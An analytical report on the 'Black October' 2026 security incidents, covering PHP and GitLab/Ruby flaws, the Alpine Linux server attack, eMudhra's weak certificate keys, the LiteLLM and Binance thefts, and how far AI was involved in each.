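The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that the flaws affected every PHP system it supported, and took some of those systems offline until it could patch them safely. The Internet Archive, an online library, also went offline briefly. Visitors to MoveTheNeedle.news, a smaller site, saw an error message on Wednesday afternoon because its IT specialist had closed the site until he could install the update.

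None of these reports records a break-in at a site that closed. Some headlines blurred the difference between a break-in and a voluntary shutdown. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* named Wikipedia and the Internet Archive, although both had chosen to take systems down. EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026) was more accurate. The disruption, including for people who needed DigiD, came from measures taken to protect against the flaws.

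Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was already reporting early attack attempts, but these are not evidence that anyone got in.

### Whether the shutdowns went too far

The Dutch response was among the most drastic. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on 22 October that many other countries had intervened less, and MoveTheNeedle.news asked whether the Netherlands had acted decisively or accepted unnecessary disruption.

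Closing a site on the morning of 21 October probably prevented few break-ins, because the Foundation knew of no working exploit in circulation before 14:00. Operators could not have known this. They had an official notice of two critical flaws, talk of attacks and no fix, and a few hours of downtime seemed less harmful than a stolen database.

Site operators had more reason to be offline once PHP had published the fix, because anyone could then study the changes. Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security company TLP:Black, described a "race to exploit" and expected attackers to compromise every vulnerable web server. Operators whose sites were already offline could install and check the patch before reopening, without having to act faster than attackers.

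Some practitioners found the affair chaotic. On 22 October shellsharks (2026), a security blogger, called the disclosure "botched" and made fun of the many people claiming credit for it. Pavur (2026), in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, recalls hearing that every hour mattered, then looking out of the window and seeing no sign of society collapsing. Pavur jokingly concedes that this is weak evidence about servers, and went on to run an experiment.

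### Did the advance notice help?

PHP's notice of 20 October officially confirmed to attackers that there were two critical flaws and gave them a deadline. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, the notice could have helped them find these two.

But most of the harm had already happened. The CVE numbers had been circulating for four and a half hours, and watchTowr had confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP's notice left out the CVE numbers, the affected versions and any description of how the flaws worked, so an attacker who had read the forum learned little from the notice beyond the new date.

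Operators learned much more, because they now had a reliable source instead of a rumour, and an exact time for the fix. In Amsterdam the notice arrived at 21:33 and the fix at 16:00 the next day, so a Dutch administrator had most of a working day to find the affected machines, arrange for staff and decide what to close. Distributors had time to finish their packages, which they would not have had if PHP had released the fix that evening. Releasing it a day earlier than planned also gave people one less day to search for the flaws.

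PHP could have said nothing and kept to its Thursday schedule, but that would have left operators with a false severity score and given attackers an extra day. Since the leak had already happened, the notice probably helped on balance. Without the leak, the same notice would have been much riskier, because it would have given people outside the embargo their first hint. Maintainers who routinely announce critical fixes in advance may need to give less notice or none.

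### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On 21 October OpenAI proposed a standard way of handling such flaws. It had led the coalition that prepared the PHP response and expects similar discoveries to increase sharply in the coming months. The plan covers critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
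2. Organisations that need a head start receive one. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, while a security company might write rules to block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
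5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while people install the patch.

Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first by considering how much an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which may be a list of warning signs to look for in network logs or a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers use it, if a public code change reveals it, or if a stalled repair increases the danger.

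The first and last of those provisions address weaknesses in the PHP case. A rule about stalled repairs might have forced an earlier decision on the memory flaw. Testing a fix with frontier models is also sensible, though it does not guarantee that the fix is complete, since PHP had to finish one of its October fixes in November.

The second and fourth stages give more organisations time to prepare, but telling more people also raises the risk of a leak. PHP's embargo failed with about 100 vendors involved. OpenAI accepts that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and it has asked for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. A smaller group would be less likely to leak, but the suppliers left out could start work only when attackers did. Small hosting companies would probably lose most, because they protect fewer people and have less experience with secret information,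 which makes them more likely to be left out.

The plan could still lead to another dispute like Chainguard's. Maintainers make the final decision about who gets early access, and attacks in the wild are a reason to revisit the timetable. But Chainguard and the PHP team disagreed about whether attacks had begun, and a company that already has the patch can act on its own judgment. A clearer rule would specify what counts as evidence of an attack, who checks it and how quickly the whole group must be told.

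Such a plan could also give an AI company power by letting it learn early about many of the most dangerous flaws in the world's software while it sells the models that find them. The maintainers' final say limits the company's influence over disclosure, but volunteers who depend on the company for models and expert help may find its advice hard to refuse.

OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. It also imagines permanently scanning the whole internet and either warning the owners of vulnerable sites or repairing the sites directly. Direct repairs could reach abandoned servers that nobody will update in response to an announcement. But they would change software on machines whose owners may not have agreed, and a faulty patch could break many machines at once.

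## The two GitLab flaws and the attack on Alpine Linux

On 21 October, the day of the PHP release, GitLab released its second critical fix in nine days. Programmers use GitLab to store, review and build their code, either on the company's public service, GitLab.com, or on their own organisation's servers. The company had already fixed GitLab.com when it announced each flaw, but organisations running GitLab on their own servers had to install the fixes themselves.

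A break-in at a GitLab server can harm people who don't use GitLab. An intruder who controls the server could change a program's source code or build instructions, and everyone who installs the next version would get the change along with the genuine update. The server may also hold the passwords and access tokens that automated jobs use to reach other systems.

### Two mistakes in one component

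Both flaws involve regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text, such as "any name that begins with *release*". GitLab users can put these patterns in the configuration for CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the system that automatically builds, tests and releases their code. GitLab passes the patterns to Ruby, a programming language it depends on. A part of Ruby called Onigmo compiles each pattern, or translates it into a form the computer can run.

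Crafted patterns could corrupt the server's memory during this step, according to Ruby's *Regexp compilation fixes* (2026). GitLab found that an attacker could use this to run code on the server remotely. Both October flaws are integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space the program has reserved for it, like a car's mileage counter rolling over to zero. The number was the size of the compiled pattern in the first flaw and an internal ID in the second.

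GitLab fixed four flaws of this family in a month:

| Flaw | Date of GitLab's fix | CVSS score | Login needed | Oldest version listed as affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-89078 | 23 September | 9.9 | Yes | 19.2 |
| CVE-2026-93577 | 23 September | 9.9 | Yes | 19.2 |
| CVE-2026-97229 | 12 October | 10.0 | No | 19.2 |
| CVE-2026-110264 | 21 October | 10.0 | No | 7.0 |

GitLab fixed CVE-2026-97229 in versions 19.4.2, 19.3.5 and 19.2.8, which also repaired 23 other vulnerabilities (Smith, *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine*, 2026). According to GitLab's entry in the public CVE database, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-97229* (2026), an outsider could "under certain conditions" have run code on the server without logging in. The Swedish government's computer emergency team, CERT-SE, advised organisations to install the fix quickly and search their logs for past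 break-ins (*GitLab rättar kritisk sårbarhet*, 2026).

**CVE-2026-110264** affects every GitLab version back to 7.0, released in 2014, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026). GitLab released seven fixed versions, including four for older branches that it no longer normally repairs, a step it reserves for severe problems. It offered no temporary workaround and did not explain what conditions an attacker needed, so administrators could not tell from their settings whether they were safe. It published two rules for spotting attempts in a server's logs and reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw in attacks.

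The fixes of 12 October repaired a different mistake in Onigmo from the one behind the second flaw, and Ruby's developers had to fix each separately. Administrators who had promptly installed 19.4.2 had to install 19.4.3 nine days later. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that the earlier fixes were not enough.

One of the September flaws is more closely related to October's. Ruby traces CVE-2026-93577 and CVE-2026-97229 to the same bug, so GitLab's September fix apparently left another way to exploit it. The remaining way was more serious because attackers didn't need to log in.

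The version numbers for the first three flaws may also be misleading. GitLab normally repairs only its current release and the two before it, which on 12 October were 19.4, 19.3 and 19.2. The lower limit of 19.2 could therefore reflect which versions GitLab still supported rather than when the flaws first appeared. Anyone running 19.1 had little reason to assume they were safe, and by 21 October they needed to update anyway.

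Attackers had used a different GitLab flaw in September. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that CVE-2026-85706 let outsiders read any file on a GitLab server without logging in, and that attacks began one day after its disclosure. It was a path traversal, a mistake that lets a request reach files outside its permitted folder, and did not involve regular expressions.

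### Who found them

The Hacker News attributes all four regular-expression flaws to one researcher, who uses the name joaxcar. Ruby's developers identify joaxcar as Johan Carlsson and thank Carlsson for discovering the bug behind CVE-2026-97229. Carlsson reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

Neither Ruby's developers nor The Hacker News mention AI in discussing Carlsson's work. A researcher who has learned how one component fails often finds similar mistakes nearby, so Carlsson could have made four reports in a month without an automated search. Carlsson may also have used a model, as many researchers now do. The GitLab flaws belong to Black October because of when they appeared, but without evidence that a model was used, they can't be counted as AI discoveries, unlike the PHP flaws.

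GitLab may publish more details about the October flaws. In an August advisory, GitLab (2026) said that it publishes the details of each flaw 90 days after the fix, which would be January 2027 for these flaws. But the Russian news report *Уязвимость в GitLab, допускающая удалённое выполнение кода* (OpenNET, 2026) gave the wait as 30 days.

### The attack on Alpine Linux

Alpine Linux's developers build the system's packages from aports, a collection of code they keep on their own GitLab server. They also publish the files behind Alpine's official Docker images, which other people use as a base for their own software. Someone who could secretly alter aports might affect a great many computers.

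Alpine Linux published a detailed account, *GitLab security incident* (2026), on 28 October. Its administrators had tried to apply GitLab's fix on 13 October but mistakenly installed version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5. OpenNET had also named 19.3.4 as the fixed version the day before, though there is no evidence that Alpine's mistake came from OpenNET.

On 20 October somebody registered an account on the server and began probing it. The main attack came the next day. Over the two days the attacker submitted crafted CI configurations that crashed GitLab's worker processes eight times, four of them after the exploit had partly worked. The attacker also downloaded the GitLab image that Alpine ran, which suggested to the administrators that the attacker was "tuning the exploit to our exact build".

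GitLab had published its fix nine days before the main attack but had not released the full technical details. The attacker still had most of a working exploit, perhaps from comparing the patched version with the old one. Alpine's account does not mention AI, and skilled people were adapting exploits to particular targets long before AI models could help.

Alpine upgraded to GitLab 19.3.6 on 22 October and blocked the attacker's account the next day. The attacker tried to get back in on 25 and 26 October but failed. Then, on the 26th, the administrators discovered that the server was still vulnerable.

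### Why the upgrade did not help

GitLab had fixed CVE-2026-97229 by patching the copy of Ruby included in its official packages and images, not by changing its own code. Alpine had built its own GitLab image with standard Ruby, so upgrading GitLab left the faulty Ruby in place.

Suppose a boiler company discovers that a valve leaks. It announces a new, safe model, which its own fitters always install with a better valve. A householder who buys the new boiler but keeps the old valve has followed the announcement and still has a leak.

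The wrong version number on 13 October therefore made no difference to this flaw, because Alpine's copy of Ruby would still have contained the bug if it had installed 19.3.5 as intended. The mistake did leave the server without the other fixes in that release.

Alpine could not simply have upgraded Ruby at the same time, either, because Ruby's 3.3 and 3.4 series did not get the fix until 23 October, 11 days after GitLab's announcement. Until then, anyone running GitLab on either series would have had to notice that the fix was in Ruby and add GitLab's patches to their own copy, while attackers could already learn from the announcement where to look.

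The delay was longer for CVE-2026-89078, one of the September flaws. Ruby 4.0, the newest series, had included the fix since its first release, but Ruby's developers did not add it to the two older series until 23 October. Ruby 3.3 normally receives only security fixes at this stage, but the developers made an exception because GitLab had assigned CVE numbers to the problems.

### Whether the attacker got in

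Alpine found no evidence that the attacker had run code on the server. It found no unexpected files, keys or processes, and the web records showed no private data going back to the attacker. The attempts to get back in on 25 and 26 October also weakly suggest that the attacker had not left a hidden way in.

But the administrators could not rule out a break-in. The eight crashes came from failed attempts, and a successful one would have caused no crash and left no trace in the web logs. Some other logs from the day of the attack were gone. Neither Alpine nor its hosting company had kept records of the server's outgoing connections, which might have revealed any theft of data.

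If the attack succeeded, the attacker could have reached users' names and email addresses, scrambled versions of their passwords, access credentials and private code. Alpine treated the server as compromised. It closed GitLab to everyone except developers and build machines on 27 October, rebuilt it from scratch with a fixed version of Ruby, reset every password and replaced GitLab's secret keys. The server reopened on 29 October.

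The evidence that Alpine's software is safe is stronger, because much of it was outside the attacker's reach. The administrators compared the changes to aports from 20 to 22 October with a developer's own copy and with the records of all 45 build machines. Each change had come from a known developer. Every package built between 20 and 24 October, and four official releases from the 21st, matched the verified code. Alpine's package-signing keys, which let users check that a package is genuine, had never been on the GitLab server. The first checks covered nothing after 24 October, but the server stayed vulnerable until the 27th, so Alpine began extending them to the remaining days.

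Press reports differed on whether the flaw had been exploited. The Hacker News wrote that an attacker "tried to exploit" it, while *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) stated in its headline and summary that hackers had exploited it. The second wording is defensible if crashing a process counts as exploitation, because the attacker did trigger the bug. "Tried" is the better description, however, because many readers would take "exploited" to mean that the attacker had gained control of the server, which Alpine has not found.

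GitLab rated CVE-2026-97229 as exploitable without a login, but the attacker who targeted Alpine first created an account. The attack therefore doesn't show how easily someone could exploit the flaw without one.

### Fixing the program but not its parts

Modern programs contain many components, called dependencies, that other people wrote, so a server can be vulnerable even when GitLab itself is up to date. Alpine believed for four days that its upgrade had fixed the flaw.

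The CVE numbers can make this harder to notice. All four belong to GitLab, and Ruby requested none of its own, at least at first. Ruby's developers have generally considered it unsafe to compile patterns from untrusted people, which would make the problem partly GitLab's responsibility. But they admitted that their documentation was unclear on this point, and they had treated similar bugs as Ruby vulnerabilities in 2022 and 2024. In the meantime they advised people to track the Ruby bugs under GitLab's numbers. A security scanner that looks up each program by name and version could easily report an upgraded GitLab as safe without checking which Ruby it uses.

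Other Ruby programs were at risk only if they compiled patterns that an attacker could control.

Alpine now plans to install critical GitLab fixes within a day and to check every release for patches that its own build needs. The checks would have mattered more in October, because installing the fixes sooner would still have left Alpine with the same unrepaired Ruby. The project will also keep logs for longer than 14 days, record outgoing connections and sign its releases so that people can verify them without relying on GitLab.

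On 18 November, Ruby's *Security advisories* (2026) announced seven more vulnerabilities in the October releases that had fixed the GitLab bugs. The developers knew of demonstrations in which some of the flaws led to remote code execution. Several again involved regular expressions, but others arose when a program changed the case of crafted text, for example from lower to upper. Changing case is a much more ordinary operation than compiling an untrusted pattern, and October's advice to avoid such patterns would not have protected against the case-changing flaws.

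Ruby credits four of the seven to Stephan Lipp of the security firm Ada Logics together with Anthropic. Because Anthropic is an AI company, a model likely helped, but the advisory doesn't state this. Administrators who had installed Ruby 3.3.13 in October to fix the GitLab flaw then needed to update to 3.3.14.

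## Other flaws and breaches counted in Black October

PHP and GitLab were two of the eight cases Silcock surveyed on 23 October. The others were weak keys at eMudhra, a company that issues security certificates; a bug in the code library musl; a leak of Linux vulnerabilities; and incidents involving the hosting company Railway, the AI package LiteLLM and the database company PingCAP. Six days later thieves emptied wallets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the theft came first in later lists.

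### eMudhra's guessable keys

A web browser checks a site's TLS certificate to make sure it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for these certificates by signing them. They usually sign with an intermediate certificate, which gets its authority from the company's main (root) certificate. Its safety depends on a private key, a secret number that nobody should be able to guess.

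Eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates had weak keys, as Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. The security researcher Scott Helme, who publicised the problem, wrote that one key was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number. A 384-bit number has about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible values.

Anyone who worked out a key could have forged a certificate for any website, then posed as that site to people whose connections they could intercept. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned on 21 October that six of the affected authorities issued website certificates and two were for code signing (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). Computers use code signing to check who published a program, so a forged signature can make malicious software look legitimate.

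In its first statement, on 20 October, eMudhra (2026) described an incident involving "a specific set of intermediate CA certificates". On 22 October the company announced that its board had decided to withdraw voluntarily from the global certificate business. By then Firefox, Apple and Chrome were blocking the eight certificates, so it had little of that business left.

The extent of the harm is less clear. On 26 October eMudhra said that the incident had not affected any of its customers in the Middle East and Africa, and that its digital-signature products were safe. But a forged certificate could carry any site's name, so visitors to sites that had never dealt with eMudhra were also at risk. Greig and Kumar describe what attackers could have done with the keys, but that isn't evidence that anyone did it.

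Nobody would need AI to guess the number four.

### Leaked flaws, lost keys and a poisoned package

The next five cases are smaller, or at least less fully described. Silcock discusses all five. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), an article for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, briefly mentions three.

- **musl:** This is a C library, a set of basic routines that programs written in the language C use for jobs such as reading files. Alpine Linux is built around it. As with PHP, a flaw in musl can endanger programs whose own authors made no mistake.
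- **Linux:** Somebody accidentally posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. A slip like this changes when outsiders hear about a flaw, but the flaw was there already.
- **Railway:** The company runs other people's programs on its servers. It lost users' API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach online services. Silcock calls the cause a bug.
- **PingCAP:** Nanos and colleagues list the company, which makes the database TiDB, among those that suffered a breach.
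- **LiteLLM:** This was a supply chain attack, in which someone tampers with a component that other people install. The password stealer mentioned earlier went into a release on 21 or 22 October.

Entries this brief can't establish how an attacker got in or how much a company lost. Nanos and colleagues also list a global Microsoft 365 outage and a router upgrade that grounded US flights, but they don't present either as an attack.

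LiteLLM is the clearest case of AI software as a target. It connects programs to AI services, so a computer that runs it may hold keys to several paid accounts, and thieves can use those keys at the owner's expense. *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears* (Knutsson, 2026) describes a start-up founder who woke to $449 in OpenAI and Anthropic charges after someone stole API keys.

Nanos and colleagues argue that Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, have led attackers to target smaller companies that rent out AI chips or run models for customers. Their reasoning is presumably that people whom Anthropic shuts out will look for access elsewhere. That could be a further motive for some thefts of AI credentials, but it has no obvious connection to a bug in musl.

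### The theft from Binance

The Binance theft was by far the most expensive event of the month. It took place on 29 October, but the attackers had been working towards it since June. Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, gives the sequence from the exchange's incident report:

- **June:** An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets went looking for a popular AI coding tool and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
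- **September:** Someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a recruitment site. After two interviews, one of them with a fictitious company's supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software missed.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June.
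- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to reach the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets within four minutes, before moving on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

#### How much the thieves took

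Reports put the loss at $6 billion or $6.34 billion, and the two figures are consistent. The $6 billion figure comes from the FBI, which wrote of "more than $6 billion", as Radcliffe quotes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Binance's *Security Incident Update* had given "around $6.3B" on 30 October, and the company's later report refined this to about $6.34 billion.

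Binance said its figure of $6.34 billion in affected assets might change as it reconciled its accounts and as token prices moved, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, followed $6.36 billion in transfers, about 0.3% more, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

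By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, but not the remaining $3.5 billion or so. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

#### Who did it, and what AI had to do with it

The dispute over who carried out the theft is more serious than the one over the amount. On 31 October the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean operation behind a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). North Korea denies it. Several cryptocurrency experts had already said the theft looked like North Korean work, and Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats during the year.

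Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the hack in its headline to vibe coding, which means letting an AI model write software with little human checking. The incident report supports a much weaker link to AI. An engineer's search for an AI coding tool led to an infection by a tampered program that was not itself an AI tool. The attackers learned from that infection whom to target, but they got back in through the fake job interview. The report's sequence of events doesn't include a bug in AI-written code.

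The internal AI tool is a better reason to connect the theft with AI. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The tool's model may have done some of the attackers' work, or the tool may have helped them only because it had access to other engineers' computers, as many ordinary administration tools do. Markovic's and Constantin's accounts do not establish which. Constantin adds that security experts have warned that North Korean groups may be using AI in such thefts, but that general warning is weak evidence that the attackers used AI in this theft.

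### AI's documented role in each case

*Black October is causing *billions* in damages per PER DAY* (Mark, 2026) lists a Chinese state campaign in which AI agents ran break-ins. The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries over 11 days, and the security company CrowdStrike reportedly found that about 140 of them had been breached.

In the table below, a blank cell means that the accounts cited so far document no such link.

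| Event | Flaw found with AI | Attack carried out with AI | AI software as the target | No AI link shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHP2Shell, fixed 21 October | Yes, though a developer had noticed one flaw in 2024 | | | |
| GitLab flaws, fixed 12 and 21 October | | | | Yes |
| Attack on Alpine Linux, 20 to 26 October | | | | Yes |
| eMudhra's weak keys, 20 October | | | | Yes |
| musl flaw, by 23 October | | | | Yes |
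| Linux flaws in the wrong chat, by 23 October | | | | Yes |
| Railway's lost keys, by 23 October | | | | Yes |
| PingCAP breach, by 23 October | | | | Yes |
| LiteLLM password stealer, 21 or 22 October | | | Yes | |
| Binance theft, 29 October | | Unclear | Yes, an internal tool | |
| Chinese state campaign, listed by 2 November | | Yes, according to CrowdStrike as Mark reports | | |

Seven of the eleven events have no documented link to AI. Only one is clearly listed as an attack carried out with AI, and that listing relies on a second-hand account.

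The blank cells don't prove that AI wasn't involved. Criminals seldom describe their tools, and researchers who find a flaw with a model may not mention it. Investigators may also struggle to tell whether a person or a model wrote the malware. But anyone who says that AI caused the month's break-ins needs evidence that it was used in them, beyond their timing.

The columns also require different responses. When a security firm uses a model to find an old flaw, the main problem is getting the fix installed before attackers exploit the flaw. When criminals poison an AI package, the problem is the familiar one of trusting other people's code, and they might have chosen any popular package that handled valuable passwords. Restricting access to powerful models could slow attackers who depend on them, but it would not have helped with eMudhra's keys.

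### One month, several causes

Several major incidents can fall in the same month by chance. Suppose that they happen independently and average two a month. By the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events, about 5% of months would have five or more, and there would be nearly an even chance of at least one such month in any year. A long list of incidents in October is therefore not enough to rule out coincidence. The calculation can't show that October was a coincidence, because the average of two is invented and real incidents sometimes influence one another.

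Several of the events also began well before October, but the public heard of them all that month. The attackers first reached a Binance engineer in June, and PHP's developers had known about the memory flaw since 2024.

More people were looking for flaws, too, as the large number of reports to PHP's security team suggests. This is probably the best argument that AI was a common cause, because models make searching easier for everyone. Easier searching could explain a surge in disclosures, but not the incidents that involved a fake job interview or a message sent to the wrong chat.

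Press coverage probably increased the number of incidents counted in Black October. Once the name existed, writers applied it to incidents that might otherwise have received a short report or none. Fox News used it for the story of the $449 bill, while others used it for the $6.34 billion theft. Mark's list includes an exposed database of 220 million Vietnamese airline records that researchers had found in June and reported on 22 October.

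Much of the rest was ordinary crime. Hackmageddon, a long-running tracker of publicly reported incidents, counted 438 for the month in its *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026). It attributed 44.1% of them to cybercrime and could not determine the motive for nearly half. Malware was the most common identified technique, at 15.7%, ahead of exploiting vulnerabilities. As before, attackers most often got in through internet-facing programs.

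One large case can also account for most of a monthly total. Binance accounted for 97.4% of October's $6.469 billion in cryptocurrency losses, according to a tally cited in *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (EconoTimes, 2026). The tally included 45 incidents, and the other 44 cost about $170 million combined. Incident counts can vary even within one industry. A separate tally for the same month found almost the same losses but 56 incidents.

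Specialists interviewed for *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) said that ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws had intensified during the year. But they also said that better detection, new disclosure rules and incomplete records made it impossible to calculate a definitive increase across all kinds of attack.

### The figure of 129 incidents

The most quoted sign of a surge in Mark's list is its total of 129 incidents in ten days, 21 of which would rank among the biggest of a normal year. Mark posted the list on 2 November on Investment Watch Blog, a site that offers "unfiltered news and market signals". The text refers to "my last tweet", so it evidently began as a post on X. Its opening does not name the person who counted the incidents.

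It also opens without a rule for what counts as one incident. The 21 "year-level" cases are those that would be among the biggest in a typical year, but the author sets no threshold in money, records or people affected. The ten highest-ranked entries suggest that there was no consistent rule:

- The entry for Japan covers 830 data leaks, including those at the retailer Muji and the Foreign Ministry. If the author had counted them separately, the total would have passed 950.
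- The Chinese campaign, with about 140 reported victims, is also one incident.
- Another entry describes an unreleased Anthropic model that found 62 serious flaws in the Chrome browser. The author labels this as lab work.
- A Linux flaw has its own entry, with no mention of an attack that used it.

The ten-day period is also imprecise. The author mentions the FBI's finding against North Korea, so the post dates from 31 October at the earliest, and the ten days began no earlier than 21 October. But the entry for Japan gives 830 leaks for October, not for those ten days.

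Some attacks on the list would be serious in any month, regardless of the list's stated total. Hackers took over official air-raid alert apps in both Ukraine and Russia on the same night and sent false nuclear warnings to phones in Kyiv. Others stole personal data on about 750,000 people in Moldova, a third of the population.

Hackmageddon counted 438 incidents in October, or about 141 every ten days, so by that measure the anonymous author's 129 in ten days isn't unusual. Because the two counts follow different rules, the comparison can't show that the author missed anything. But it does mean that the claim of an extraordinary ten days depends on the 21 severe cases, and there is no published definition of "severe".

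The accompanying claim of "billions" in damage per day has a similar weakness. The Binance theft averages about $630 million a day over ten days, before subtracting the frozen funds. The other 128 incidents would have had to cost nearly $14 billion for the total to reach even $2 billion a day. Neither number can serve as evidence of how much hacking increased, because no method is given for either. Individual entries are more useful when they name an investigator, as the entry on the Chinese campaign names CrowdStrike.

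## What was seen of attacks on the PHP flaws

Attackers sent hundreds of thousands of hostile requests to PHP servers in the week after the fix. The best-documented campaign of break-ins took over about 25 machines. The numbers differ so much partly because of what each observer could see.

### How observers detect attacks

Attackers who know about a flaw might do three things. They might scan servers to identify the software each one runs, attempt to exploit the flaw to see if it works, or break into a server.

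In October, security companies often reported "exploitation" without making clear what they meant. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel thought some were describing targeted attacks by skilled, probably state-backed groups, while others were counting mass attempts with exploits that worked only in a laboratory. He told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that the second description matched what he had seen himself.

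The evidence came from five kinds of source:

- **Decoy servers**, or honeypots, are machines that no honest visitor has a reason to contact. Some only imitate a server, so they can record an attempt but never a break-in. Others run the real, vulnerable software. Both can miss an attacker who chooses targets carefully.
- **Network sensors** watch traffic to many addresses, including unused ones. They are good for counting scans but can't show what happened inside a server.
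- **Cloud and filtering companies' logs** cover real websites, but only those of their own customers. When a filter blocks a request, nobody learns whether it would have worked.
- **Victims' investigations** give the best evidence of a break-in. They take time, many stay private, and the necessary records may be missing, as Alpine Linux found after the attack on its GitLab server.
- **Attackers' own files**, which investigators occasionally recover, may list both the targets and the results. Outsiders can rarely check them.

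### Attempts before the fix

MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys, recorded the earliest reported attempt on 17 October. CJ Moses described that single attempt on Amazon's security blog on 22 October, so Amazon probably searched its older records once it knew what to look for. If so, the lack of an earlier date is weak evidence that nobody had tried the same thing on its decoys before.

Decoys run by the security company OffSeq received their first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about two hours after Calif published its video and 16 hours before PHP released its fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counts only nine source addresses over the first 48 hours. Five of them sent a different kind of request, which first arrived more than two hours after the fix. Those senders may have learned from the published code. The decoys only imitated PHP, so no attack on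 them could have succeeded.

GreyNoise, which runs a larger network of sensors, reports first seeing related activity at 08:36 UTC on 21 October. Nothing links this activity to the early builds Chainguard had released 55 minutes before. It came from a tool that identified itself as a scanner and included one of the CVE numbers, which had been public since the previous afternoon. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several other security companies also saw attempts before the fix.

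### Many attempts, few successes

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began shortly after the release. Attempts had reached millions by the next day, according to the headline of *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive described a huge rise in targeted attempts, but *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the attackers had "limited success".

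The table gives the more detailed counts. The Delft and Perplexity counts come from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and the GreyNoise counts come from its own *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

| Observer | Date of count | Activity recorded | Confirmed successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffSeq | 22 October | Attempts from 9 addresses | None possible |
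| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | 26 October | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries | None given |
| Perplexity | 26 October | Attacks on a set of vulnerable decoys | 35, on decoys set up to be easy targets |
| GreyNoise | 28 October | 209,276 attempts and 30,163 scans from 414 addresses | 2, on its own vulnerable decoys |

GreyNoise counts a success only when one of its vulnerable decoys runs the attacker's commands. The first success came at 05:14 UTC on 28 October, a week after the fix, and the second came from the same address. By 29 October, GreyNoise had counted at least six. Dividing successes by attempts would not give the attackers' success rate, because many attempts used exploits that could not have worked on any system.

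Some of the attempts were ordinary cybercrime. The security companies Arctic Wolf and Cobalt linked attempts they had seen to botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals use to knock websites offline. The attackers were trying to add more machines to these networks.

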